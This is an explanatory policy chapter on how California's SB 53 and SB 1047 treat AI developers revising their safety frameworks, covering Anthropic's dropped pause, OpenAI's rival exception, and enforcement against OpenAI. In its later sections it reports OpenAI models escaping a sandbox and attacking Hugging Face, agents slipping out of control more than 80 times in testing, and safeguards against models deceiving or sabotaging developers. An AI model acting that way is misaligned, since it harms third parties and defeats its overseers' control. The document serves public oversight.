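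On 1 December, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom hoped for a special session, which would let the new laws take effect immediately, but the decision to call one will more likely fall to Becerra, who describes the agency's report as "a starting point that I will build on".

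## When developers rewrite their frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 provided for updates, while only eight set conditions for halting development. How much a legal duty adds to these frameworks therefore depends partly on what happens when a company changes them.

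Without a specific law, a company follows whatever amendment procedure it has set for itself. SB 1047 would have let a developer amend its protocol by the procedure written in it and given the developer 30 days to publish the change. The developer would still have owed reasonable care, whatever the new version contained. SB 53 kept the 30-day deadline and also requires the developer to publish a justification for any material change, but it sets no minimum standard for the new version.

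In both texts, the 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so a company could weaken its framework, release a model the next day and tell the public weeks later. Anthropic's own policy rules this out by requiring the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

It can also be unclear which document the law requires a company to follow. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks and calls its responsible scaling policy voluntary. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements and kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it. SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that the Attorney General could argue that the voluntary documents count too. If that argument failed, a company could put its strongest commitments in a document that SB 53 did not require it to follow.

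### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to stop training stronger models for a time if its scaling ran ahead of "our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The second version, from October 2024, kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are mostly in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams:

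- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

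These are the situations in which Anthropic has the least to lose by waiting. Neither promise applies if several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so.

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its framework was that one company cannot control the total risk. It argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

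Anthropic replaced the pause with regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as ambitious but not "hard commitments". By April it had met two of these goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Neither goal required Anthropic to hold back a model, though the work may be useful.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always been able to amend the policy with its board's approval, so the change did not break its own rules. The critics' complaint is still serious, because a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing becomes difficult, and Anthropic withdrew its promise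 before then.

Anthropic's argument also supports legislation, because a rule that applies to every developer removes the disadvantage of being the only careful one. Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

Under SB 1047, Anthropic could still have deleted the pause from its protocol, but it would have remained subject to the bill's ban on releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would also have applied to OpenAI, Google and any other developer of a covered model doing business in California. It would not have stopped anyone from training a more dangerous model, so it would not have directly replaced the part of Anthropic's promise that concerned training.

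Suppose Anthropic had trained a model whose safeguards against weapons misuse were not ready, and a rival was about to release a similar model. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to wait. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could release the model if its leaders judged that the benefits justified the risk, though it would have to explain its reasoning. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the remaining risk was unreasonable. Anthropic could have argued that its model added little to a danger the rival had already created, but a court would have made the final decision.

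SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change. If the pause was part of the framework that the law requires, Anthropic had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It published both on the first day. If the pause was only in the company's voluntary policy, the law did not apply to the change.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had released a version of its framework that requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk, but lets OpenAI lower that requirement if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

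OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to this exception. The company would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Google DeepMind had written a similar but looser reservation into version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

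OpenAI's exception is harder to regulate than Anthropic's revision, because OpenAI can use it without changing its framework. Under SB 53, a company that relied on such an exception would be following its framework if it met the exception's conditions. It could violate the law by falsely claiming to have met them, since SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

Under SB 1047, the weaker safeguards would still have had to amount to reasonable care, and sometimes they might have. In the earlier example, a $5 million safeguard was worth buying because it made a $500 million cyberattack two percentage points less likely. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, many attackers will use that model instead, and OpenAI's safeguard might reduce the chance of an attack by only 0.2 points. It would then save $1 million on average, and OpenAI could reasonably drop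 it.

The result changes if the attack could cause a larger disaster, with $100 billion of damage. Even 0.2 points would then be worth $200 million, and OpenAI would have to keep the safeguard. SB 1047 would therefore have limited the exception without banning it. The bill would also have required wording that a third party could readily check. That would have been a problem for OpenAI, because people can easily disagree about whether an adjustment "meaningfully" increases the overall risk.

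### Changing a promise just before it applies

Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first put its level 3 protections into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its level 3 security standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. According to Anthropic, version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they had state backing.

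The change may have been sensible, since an employee with legitimate access is very hard to guard against. But if Anthropic had applied the old standard and fallen short, it would have broken its policy. By amending the policy first, it avoided the question of whether it met that standard. SB 53 would have allowed this as long as Anthropic published a justification. SB 1047 would also have allowed the amendment, but Anthropic would still have had a separate duty to take reasonable precautions against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. The Attorney General could have argued that this duty covered insiders.

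Some revisions are improvements. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. A law that barred companies from loosening any promise would have blocked this change too.

The table shows how each of the three main revisions would have fared. For the two 2025 revisions, the SB 53 column shows what would have happened if the law had already been in force.

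| Revision | No specific law | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its unilateral pause (2026) | Left alone | Exposed; release at an unreasonable risk still forbidden | Exposed if the pause was in the legal framework, otherwise left alone |
| OpenAI may lower safeguards after a rival's release (2025) | Left alone | Exposed; use of the exception forbidden where it fell below reasonable care | Exposed, with no limit on its use beyond OpenAI's own conditions |
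| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard (2025) | Left alone | Exposed; legal duty to secure the model unchanged | Exposed |

Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have forbidden any of the three changes to the frameworks' text. SB 1047 would have limited what the companies could do afterwards. SB 53 would mainly have required them to explain the changes, which Anthropic and OpenAI did without that requirement.

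### Alleged breaches since SB 53 took effect

A company that changes its framework before acting is in a much safer legal position than one that acts first. The first public allegation of a breach, in February 2026, concerned this difference. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

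OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were required only for models that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It had explained this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model.

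Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had a different name when it co-sponsored SB 1047, did not find the wording ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have either admitted that it had not followed its plan or updated the plan before the release. An update would have taken OpenAI little effort and made the new model easy to defend under SB 53.

Ambiguity would have been a worse defence under SB 1047, which required a protocol to state its requirements objectively and specifically. A developer that called its own wording ambiguous would have come close to admitting a different violation. California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

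The second allegation followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026) quotes several specialists who thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI did not answer questions about whether they had, but promised a technical report after a review. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold. He admitted that the text was open to dispute, since it referred to flaws "of all severity levels" and those used in the attack might not have been severe enough.

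Johnston also pointed out that the models had operated independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer say that they lacked long-range autonomy. This is a good argument about the models involved in the attack, but it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. In August, before confirming that any model had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI began rewriting the framework that contained the promise to halt, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes.

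The third allegation, made in September, concerned missing risk assessments. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. Forlini found no such tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. That does not explain the missing tiers, particularly for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case any violation would depend on whether it had promised to publish them.

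### What the state has done

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the Attorney General to sue for SB 53's penalties and bases the amount on the severity of the violation. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

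Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

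OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

Both laws in the caption are much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of all kinds. If the suit succeeds, it will show that a company can face legal consequences for misleading safety promises even without a law on safety frameworks. But the state would have to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people or that its conduct was a public nuisance. Under SB 53, it only has to prove that a company failed to follow its framework.

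Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought up to $100 million over a model that cost $1 billion to train, if the models met the bill's thresholds and a failure to follow the protocol had led to the theft of data from Hugging Face. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.
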